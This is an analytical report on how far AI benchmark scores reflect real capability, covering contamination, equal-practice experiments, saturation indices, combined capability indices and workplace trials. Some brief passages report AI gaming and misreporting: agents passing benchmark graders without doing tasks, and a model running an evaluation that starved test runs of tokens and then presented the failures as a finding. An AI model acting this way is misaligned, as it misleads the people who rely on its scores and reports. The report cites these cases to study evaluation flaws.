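| MMLU | Exams written for people | Letter against a key | Faulty questions; dependence on the harness | Either way | Expert review; reruns with three harnesses |
| Humanity's Last Exam | New questions that models had failed | Short answer against a key | Wrong or disputed answers in the key | Too low | Expert audits |
| GSM8K | New problems by contractors | Final number against a key | Memorised problems and practice on similar ones | Too high for some models | New matching problems (GSM1k) |
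| FrontierMath | Private problems by mathematicians | Exact answer against a key | Errors in 42% of problems | Too low | AI-assisted review |
| ARC-AGI | Puzzles and games made for the test | Whole grid correct; later, number of actions | Familiar puzzle types; later, a harness that dropped the model's reasoning | Probably too high; later, too low | Traces in a model's reasoning; reruns with another harness |
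| HumanEval | Short problems written by hand | Running tests | Tests that missed mistakes | Too high | About 80 times as many tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real bug reports and feature requests | Running the project's tests | Unfair tests; solutions in training data | Both | Audits by engineers |
| BFCL | Requests by experts and users | Function call against a key | Rejection of correct calls | Too low | Reworded requests; a more tolerant checker |
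| τ-bench | Simulated customers | Final state of a database | Credit for doing nothing | Too high | An agent that returned empty responses |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' own prompts | Votes | Tuning to voters' tastes; choice among private variants | Too high | A test of the version Meta released |

On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), FrontierMath and BFCL, the main failure made models look worse than they were, although memorisation, which inflates scores, gets most of the attention. The direction of the error seems to depend partly on a benchmark's age. A new, difficult benchmark tends to understate ability, because nobody has yet found its broken items and its harness may be too restrictive. Scores start to overstate ability later, once developers have had time to train on its items or similar ones. This is only a rough guide, since HumanEval's lenient tests overstated ability from the start.

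The problem was rarely visible in the headline score. To find it, someone had to write new test items, read the existing ones closely or run the same model in a different harness.

### Four ways a score can rise

A higher score may mean a model has become more capable. It may also come from leaked test items, from training on the test task (practice on similar material), or from gaming, which raises a score without raising the ability it is meant to measure.

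Training on leaked test items raises a model's score only on those items, so the gain disappears on new problems of the same kind, as it did for some models on GSM1k. Practice on thousands of school maths problems also helps a model with new ones, but may not help with questions in another form. Greater ability should help with both, and with work that doesn't resemble a benchmark. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are good evidence of greater ability because nobody could have trained a model on the solution to an unsolved problem.

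No single test catches every form of gaming. Hiding a project's later history stops a model from looking up the official fix for a SWE-bench item, and scoring the best of 27 Arena variants again on new votes removes the luck that helped it get chosen. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) also reports that an agent could satisfy the graders of leading agent benchmarks without doing the tasks.

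The same model can also get different scores. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed with a different harness, and GPT-5.2's score was different on the corrected version of HLE.

### Giving every model the same practice

Practice is hard for outsiders to detect because developers seldom publish their training data, and a model can practise a task without seeing any of the benchmark's items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, avoided the problem by giving every model the same practice before testing it.

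They used 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had the extra training that turns them into assistants. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest 70 billion. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because from about then developers' reports began to mention such practices as adding question-and-answer material to the main training data. To allow for differences in computing, they fitted this equation:

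A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the compute used in training, and r is the score from random guessing. Scores start to rise above r when log C passes c, and α sets how fast they rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same compute.

They then trained all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems before testing them on GSM8K. The table also includes ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both in multiple-choice form.

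| Benchmark | Newer models' lead (points) | Lead after the same practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the leads in the last column is statistically significant.

Models still scored differently after so much practice, and training compute explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores. Large models still outscored small ones, but newer models no longer outscored older ones.

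In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a similar lead artificially by training copies of older models on tasks like those in the benchmarks. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving both groups further training of this kind cut each lead to 0.6 points. Such training can therefore produce a gap like the real one, and giving it to both groups can remove a gap known to be artificial. This makes it the most likely cause of the real gap, but doesn't prove it.

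The multiple-choice results also help to separate the effect of practice from that of leaked items. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested MMLU without showing the options, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to 0.8. Harnesses usually test ARC Challenge and HellaSwag this way, by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability, and there the newer models led by only 0.1 and 1.2 points. Memorised answers should have helped whether or not the options were shown, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice. The researchers had no comparable test for GSM8K, so leaks may explain some of the newer models' 19-point lead there, although the largest gaps on GSM1k were only about 8 points.

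These results compare models at equal computing, so they do not mean that AI stopped improving in 2023. Newer models were often trained with more computing, and some used it to make smaller models that are easier to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of training computation, and it takes much less computing to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters. The experiment also ends with the models of 2024, so it can't show how much practice has contributed to scores since then.

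Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well each pair of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of 76% of model pairs on average before equal practice and 88% after.

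Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that the choice of training data changed one small model's accuracy on MATH-500 by over 16%. Their alternative is to train the model on the benchmark itself, first on one question with its answer, and then on the other questions without answers, where it is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

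With this method, specially trained maths models lost almost all of their 27-point average lead over their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One exception, a model trained on a stronger model's output, kept its lead, so it had probably gained ability.

Qwen is an awkward choice for this experiment because it could reproduce much of MATH-500 from memory, and training on the questions may have helped it recall their answers. Wang and Heckel guarded against overfitting by training Qwen on half of the questions and testing it on the rest, but it could have memorised both halves years earlier. They saw a similar pattern with Llama models, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

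### When practice is legitimate

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider it malpractice to train on the test task. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up. Benchmark makers often invite such training, and both GSM8K and τ-bench come with training tasks.

Whether practice makes a score misleading depends on what people use the score to claim. A company that needs accurate function calls benefits from a model that has practised them, so a BFCL score raised by practice is still useful to it, at least for similar tools. The same amount of practice on ARC puzzles defeats the purpose of ARC-AGI, which is to test how a system handles a kind of task it hasn't met. School maths is in between, because practice makes a model better at word problems but makes its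 GSM8K score weaker evidence of general reasoning.

A model's ordinary score is more useful for readers who want to use the model as it comes, and Zhang and colleagues agree that direct testing remains useful for this. Readers who plan to train the model further, or who want to know whether a new training method is better than an old one, learn more from a comparison after equal practice. That comparison is possible only with models that outsiders can train, which rules out many commercial ones.

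Developers can at least show that practice did not include the test itself. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K, AIME and τ²-bench. The developers looked for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meanings. Such a check can find copied or paraphrased items, but it doesn't measure how much the remaining practice helped.

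### An index of saturation

If developers keep training models for the same benchmark, the models' scores should eventually cluster near the top. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are that close but not approaching the ceiling, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

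Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. The first step is the standard error of the difference:

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

Here m is an "effective" number of items, which they set at the square root of the real number. They made this choice because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had tiny standard errors. The rest is short:

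R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the gap between first and fifth place is small compared with the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of their 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, including 14 that scored at least 0.9.

The choice of m has a large effect. Suppose that the best model scores 90% on 500 items and the fifth best scores 86%.

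| Value of m | SE (points) | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √500, or about 22 | 9.7 | 0.41 | 0.84 | High |
| 500 | 2.1 | 1.95 | 0.02 | Low |

The same scores can therefore count as strong evidence of saturation or almost none. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with the true sizes, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept their label. Their ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting saturated ones.

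Using the true size wouldn't solve the problem. If five equally good models have independent errors, the highest score will exceed the lowest by about 1.6 standard errors on average. A gap of that size gives an index of only 0.07. Five such models would get the "high" label about one time in 40.

With the square root, the index errs the other way on large benchmarks, overstating saturation. On 14,000 items with scores near 90%, it classes a gap of 2.3 points as high saturation, although the gap is more than six true standard errors. A larger standard error is somewhat defensible for a benchmark like MMLU, where a change of prompt can move scores by 4 or 5 points. But the effect of prompts has no particular connection with the square root of the number of items.

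The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling and so can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, had an index of 0.99 when its best score was only about 79%. For GPQA Diamond, Akhtar and colleagues list five leading scores between 82.9% and 87.7%. The formula gives an index of about 0.88 with Diamond's 198 questions, or 0.80 with the 564 questions they list. The best score has since reached 96.4%, so models still had plenty of room to improve.

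Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, interpret the 29 cases more cautiously, as a sign that the leading models of the time scored close together. Close scores weaken conclusions drawn from small differences, but don't show that a benchmark is invalid.

### How far the study's conclusions hold

Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, and they write in their conference slides that private sets have "no protective effect" once people know what the items are like. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% Wilson interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks would be 15% to 85%, so keeping a test set private could still greatly reduce saturation or considerably increase it.

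Saturation is also a poor test of whether a benchmark's problems have stayed secret, because models can reach top scores on private problems by becoming more capable. FrontierMath's problems were kept private, and scores still reached 98% after the corrections.

Age had a weaker effect than the study's emphasis on it suggests. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks had lower saturation indices, partly because of how the index is calculated. If the scores stay at 90% and 86% while the test grows from 500 to 8,000 items, the index falls from 0.84 to 0.51. Larger tests measure small differences better, but this doesn't mean they are harder for developers to master.

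Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer, and Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as one that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. That example is out of date, since the best model now scores above 95% on both versions 1 and 2. The slides use version 1 as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end, which fits its history better.

### What each remedy can fix

New items are the best protection against leaks, and ArXivMath's monthly editions show that they needn't be expensive. LiveCodeBench's dated problems also revealed that a DeepSeek model did much better on old problems than on new ones. But models can still benefit from practice when new items are of a familiar kind, and the leading scores can still bunch together, as LiveBench's index shows. New items may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes scores from different years difficult to compare.

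Held-out sets avoid that difficulty because their items stay the same. But outsiders can't check those items, and FrontierMath had errors in two-fifths of its problems. Esposito and Zhang distinguish openness about items, which makes a benchmark easier to train on, from openness about procedures, which makes it easier to trust. An owner could keep the items secret, let independent experts check a random sample, and publish the error rate they find.

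A larger set reduces only the part of the error that comes from chance, so MMLU's 14,000 questions did nothing to prevent LLaMA-65B's 15-point change between harnesses. More items also help only if they are of the right difficulty. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the power of an item to separate leading models is

φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers have trained on the item or optimised for it. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, so an item that every leading model solves contributes little.

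In the example with scores of 90% and 86%, suppose that both models solve the same 400 easy items, and that the first solves 50 of the remaining 100 while the second solves 30. If their successes on those 100 are independent, the first model will be right where the second is wrong on 35 items, and the reverse will happen on 15. This 20-item difference is about 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.95 when the two percentages are treated as separate samples. Publishing results for each item would have made the comparison more precise without adding items.

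Experts can make a benchmark difficult, but these cases give little reason to expect their answer keys to be more accurate. Specialists wrote HLE's questions, yet reviewers found more to dispute in it than in MMLU, which students compiled from existing exams. GPQA's Diamond subset seems to have fewer errors than HLE, probably because other specialists answered each question independently.

Esposito and Zhang expect hard items to become more and more expensive as models improve, because few people can write them. FrontierMath is consistent with this, but ArXivMath isn't, because its questions come from new results that mathematicians publish anyway, and a reviewer only has to check the questions. Esposito and Zhang assume the increasing cost in their model, and their data on experts' pay comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts.

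Audits of the answer key have the strongest record. They changed scores on HLE by about 10 points and found flaws in SWE-bench Verified problems that earlier reviewers had approved. A good audit includes a random sample of items as well as those a model failed. For agent benchmarks, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a 43-point checklist that includes checking whether a pass means the agent did the task. Running an agent that does nothing is an easy first step, and it would have shown before release that such an agent scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

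Auditing cannot make an easy test hard again, so builders also need to plan when to retire a benchmark. MathArena retires each ArXivMath edition after three months, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend that builders decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. Some model developers now choose their tests by measured quality. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes how one team started with 44 candidates and kept 23, dropping MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP (another set of programming problems) in favour of cleaner variants. The team measured, for example, the share of model pairs that each benchmark could reliably separate. This measure avoids having to choose an effective size, but it requires each model's answers to individual items.

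A plateau in scores is a bad reason on its own to retire a benchmark. Scores on GPQA Diamond kept rising after the leading models had bunched together, and scores on FrontierMath passed an apparent limit of about 70% after Epoch AI corrected the problems and models improved. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, OpenAI's engineers found that many of the remaining failures came from unfair tests. A benchmark's owners can examine the unsolved items to tell whether to repair it, retire it or wait for better models. Even a benchmark that no longer separates the leading models may be worth keeping for weaker ones, as MMLU is.

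## Whether many benchmarks together measure general capability

Every benchmark has faults, but Kearns argues that many separate measurements of an ability should together give a better estimate than any single one. Errors that go in different directions tend to cancel, but combining scores doesn't remove an error that raises them all. It also assumes that the benchmarks measure something in common.

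### The common factor

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a study that Kearns describes, Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. People's scores on different mental tests also correlate, which led the psychologist Charles Spearman to propose a general factor of intelligence in 1904.

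Factor analysis estimates how much of such a pattern a hidden quantity could explain. Researchers first rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a single factor, a model's score on benchmark i is then

λᵢf + eᵢ

Here f is the model's position on the hidden factor, and eᵢ covers whatever affects only benchmark i, such as an unusual answer format. The loading, λᵢ, is how closely benchmark i follows the factor. Researchers can't observe f directly, so they use software to find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between benchmarks.

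If f also has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, benchmarks i and j have a correlation of λᵢλⱼ, and the factor explains λᵢ² of the variance in benchmark i. The average loading in Ilić and Gignac's study was 0.81, and its square, 0.656, matches their finding that the factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Two benchmarks with that loading would have a correlation of 0.66, somewhat below the observed 0.73, and Ilić and Gignac did need a second factor, which combined reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

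Ruan and colleagues (2024) reported a higher figure, about 80%, for 77 models and seven benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models (the first component). This method has no error term, so quirks of individual benchmarks get counted as part of ability, and its percentage isn't directly comparable with the 65.6%. The 80% also largely reflects the average correlation between benchmarks. If every pair of seven rescaled benchmarks correlated at 0.77, the first component would explain (1 + 6 × 0.77)/7 of the variance, or 80%.

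The strength of the common factor depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose maths and coding scores are each the sum of general ability and a separate, independent skill with a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points, as it might in a sample that runs from tiny models to very large ones, the two scores correlate at 225/(225 + 25), or 0.90. Among leading models, where the standard deviation of general ability might be only 3 points, the correlation is 9/(9 + 25), or 0.26. A strong common factor across hundreds of models is therefore weak evidence about whether the best model for maths is also the best for code.

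### Size, training effort and shared preparation

Larger models are better at most things, but in the published studies size explains only part of the factor. It explained 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's factor and 47% of the variance in the largest factor that Kearns found in another set of scores. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

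The number of parameters is a crude measure of training effort, though, because developers can train a small model on far more text. Some of the remaining correlation probably reflects differences in training effort that parameter counts miss. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models equal practice, total training computation explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores.

Model size and training computation also cause ability, so the factor can result from them and still measure a real ability. But it may add little to what we could predict from a model's training budget.

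Shared preparation is a more serious rival explanation. If ten models had equal ability, but five came from developers who had collected practice material for every popular benchmark, those five would score higher on all those benchmarks. Factor analysis would then find a strong common factor that reflected only preparation. Contamination of many benchmarks at once would have the same effect. Because factor analysis uses only the scores, it can't identify what produced the common factor, and the researcher has to choose a name for it.

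In the experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, benchmarks agreed more closely after models were given equal practice. This is evidence that unequal preparation isn't the whole explanation for the agreement, because equal practice should have reduced it if unequal preparation had produced most of it. The experiment left out the leading commercial models, so the result may not apply to them.

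### Separating size from ability

Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities" model that includes size explicitly. It assumes that several hidden capabilities lie behind the scores, and that each of them depends on size:

capability k of model j = wₖ log nⱼ + residual

Here nⱼ is the number of parameters and wₖ is how much capability k grows with size. The capabilities determine the benchmark scores through an S-shaped curve, with an error term for each benchmark. Kearns fitted this statistical model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

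An ordinary factor analysis of these scores gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variance. The new model gave three substantial factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets this as the new model removing a factor that had stood in for size.

The other results in the thesis make that interpretation doubtful. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three main factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and accounting for size added very little. The new model's three main factors all still correlate with size. The model also allows its factors to correlate with one another, so a general ability could contribute to all three.

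Measures of fit that penalise extra complexity favoured including size, while several without that penalty favoured leaving it out. Kearns then tested prediction by hiding one task at a time, fitting each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that task and predicting the rest. Kearns' model had a lower average error than Ruan and colleagues' method (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Separating size from ability is a sensible idea, but these data don't show that Kearns' model has done it.

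### The Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes a single scale of capability and estimates where each model falls on it. Old and new models have often been tested on different benchmarks, so Epoch links the benchmarks through models tested on several of them. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their scores on B help place A and C on the same scale.

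*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the approach, starts from the assumption that accuracy rises roughly in line with capability unless a benchmark is much too easy or much too hard. The current index expresses this with an S-shaped curve, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in ECI points. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that level. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone, without using a model's size, developer or release date. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

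The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. The table gives the formula's predicted scores as percentages.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 59 | 72 |
| 169 | 87 | 99.3 |
| 174 | 91 | 99.8 |

The same formula can also convert a score into an implied capability. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has an implied capability of 145.4 + ln(0.72/0.28)/0.21, or about 150. A score of 59% on WeirdML would also imply about 150. When two benchmarks imply different capabilities, the fitted estimate falls between them. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 5 percentage points in the score shifts the implied capability by about 1 ECI point on ARC-AGI and 2.5 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, is therefore more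 informative in that range, but it distinguishes models poorly near the top of its curve.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), beating the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 169, Astra should score 50%, and Fable 5.2 should score 60% if the slope is 0.08 and 74% if it is 0.21. The lead is therefore meaningful on suitably hard tests and almost invisible on ARC-AGI.

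The ECI scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that ECI points don't rise in proportion to accuracy. The zero point is also arbitrary, so a score of 174 doesn't mean 16% more capability than a score of 150. The scale has no human reference level either, so a model's ECI doesn't show whether it can do any particular job.

A single overall index hides what a model is better or worse at. When Astra came out, it led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164. Lee calculated separate indices at the time, and Astra had 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. A software company that went by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for software engineering. By late October, the overall scores were 169 for Astra and 166 for Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch refits the index as new results arrive,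 so a model's published score can move by a few points even if the model hasn't changed.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four abilities for each test-taker, human or AI. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single difficulty value suits both. Using four abilities is more realistic, but each extra ability needs more scores to estimate well, and many models have scores on only a few tests.

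In November Epoch changed its statistical method so it could estimate how likely one model is to be ahead of another. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance for Fable 5.1, where "more capable" means higher on this scale. The percentages account for noise in the scores, but not for the possibility that many developers have trained for the same 41 benchmarks.

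### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces files for long business projects | 15 |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Operates simulated office software | 5 |
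| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions on long professional documents | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source projects | 15 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks on a command line | 10 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Completes scientific tasks on a command line | 15 |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves physics research problems | 10 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions without inventing answers | 15 |
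| | HLE-Diamond | Answers expert exam questions | 10 |

Much of the index now relies on material that developers can't download. AutomationBench-AA uses 657 held-out tasks, the FrontierCode tasks are unpublished, and the company links only to an example set for AA-Briefcase. GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond remain public.

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index, whereas Epoch's method infers from the data how informative each benchmark is. Both approaches involve human judgement, because Epoch still has to choose the 41 benchmarks. An average, however, doesn't require the benchmarks to share a common factor, since any nine numbers can be averaged. Artificial Analysis calls its index a more useful comparison of language models than any other metric. Its methodology carefully describes how the tests are run, but that description isn't evidence that the index predicts anything beyond those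 tests.

Some components are hard to interpret even on their own. AA-Briefcase compares models' work in pairs, partly using other language models as judges, and produces a chess-style rating. The company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1, so a gain of 100 rating points adds 5 percentage points to the component and 0.75 points to the index. In AA-Omniscience, a third of the weight, or 5 index points, rewards a low rate of invented answers. A model that declined every question would presumably get all 5, much as the agent that did nothing scored points on τ-bench.

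Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (September 2026) found that reports of a 66–61 win for Fable 5.1 used an out-of-date version, and that the two models were level at 53 on the current one. Fable 5.2 then led version 5 with 65, according to O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026). Comparing that score with the old 66 would make the new model look slightly worse than its predecessor.

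The index also leaves out time and cost. O'Shei notes that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and wrote almost four times as much text as the median model. The model might suit a job that can run overnight, but not one where a customer is waiting.

### Rankings without capability

Paul makes the more modest claim that benchmarks can rank models without measuring what the models can do. A ranking only has to be reliable, meaning that repeating the test gives the same order, whereas a claim about capability needs evidence that the score carries over to different tasks. Paul predicts that the ranking will hold if the questions change but keep their structure, and that scores will collapse if the structure changes.

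Across 264,761 reworded questions, the model rankings stayed nearly the same, with a Kendall's τ above 0.9. Paul also found two models that both scored 100% on a test but differed about fortyfold in their sensitivity to rewording, so models with equal scores can differ greatly in dependability. Paul proposes labelling each published result as a claim about ranking or about capability, and asking for evidence that matches the claim.

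The distinction is useful, but rewording is a fairly weak test of whether a ranking holds. Changing the harness reversed the order of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Rankings of closely matched models, the ones buyers care about, are much less stable than rankings of models that differ widely in ability.

### Paid work and office tasks

Outcomes outside exams are the best check on whether any of these scores reflect general capability. OpenAI's GDPval comes closer to measuring such outcomes by having graders compare a model's work with an expert's on tasks from 44 occupations. Towards AI's *TAI #183* reports that GPT-4o won or tied 12.4% of these comparisons, GPT-5 38.8% and GPT-5.2 70.9%. GPT-5 had averaged 91% on four mathematics contests, so exam-style benchmarks overstated how useful it would be for professional tasks.

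GDPval's projects are self-contained, and Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that they miss what happens between tasks, such as meetings and building trust with clients. Another weakness is that the projects are public, though Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, has an extended version with held-out tasks. The table gives five models' percentage scores.

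| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 |

Fable 5 is last on the public tasks and first on Mercor's. Six of the ten pairs of models change order, which is evidence against the view that rankings stay the same even when scores change. The scores could be lower because Mercor's tasks are harder, but that alone wouldn't explain why Fable 5 lost 13 points and Gemini lost 27. The public tasks may have favoured models whose developers had prepared for them.

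The gap is far larger on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released. Public GDPval therefore greatly overstated how much freelance work these models could complete alone, although many of the projects involve 3D design or animation, which GDPval was not meant to represent.

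Benchmarks of work can also understate what models can do. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes how the makers of APEX-Agents, a test for banking, consulting and legal work, used language models to make the tasks harder. Epoch couldn't tell how unrepresentative of ordinary work this had made the tasks.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argued that complex benchmarks, including GDPval, are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Anson Ho, who wrote it, instead tried giving AI tasks from his own job, and it failed all of them. Epoch then extended the exercise to 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

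*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two then leading the ECI, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

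Reading a record ECI score as a measure of how well a model can replace Epoch's staff would therefore overstate the model's ability. However, two features of the test make the models look worse. First, a person's first attempt might not meet every criterion either. In METR's study of SWE-bench, maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human solutions. Second, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the average score down, as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam did.

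### Trials with people

Many people use AI as an assistant, so its usefulness also depends on how much it helps them. METR's 2025 trial randomly assigned whether 16 experienced developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to save 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. Coding benchmarks clearly overstated how useful the tools of early 2025 were for this group.

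By contrast, METR's February 2026 update reported that developers who returned for a second trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the result unreliable because many developers were no longer willing to do certain tasks without AI and left those tasks out of the trial. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the estimate of time saved is likely too low. The second trial doesn't show whether benchmarks were still overstating the benefit.

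*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by a different Hong and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Leading models at that time answered more than 80% of GPQA Diamond's science questions correctly, so here too written exams overstated how much a model could help a beginner in the laboratory.

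That conclusion applies only to a large benefit. With about 76 people in each group, the difference on a task that half of them complete would have to be roughly 16 percentage points to reach significance. The trial also can't show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help.

Mathematics is the main exception, because FrontierMath scores in the first half of 2026 understated what AI could already prove. This may be because a proof only has to be correct, which a computer can often check, whereas a chart or a research plan also has to suit its readers. Hong and colleagues saw the same division on a smaller scale, with models doing better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.
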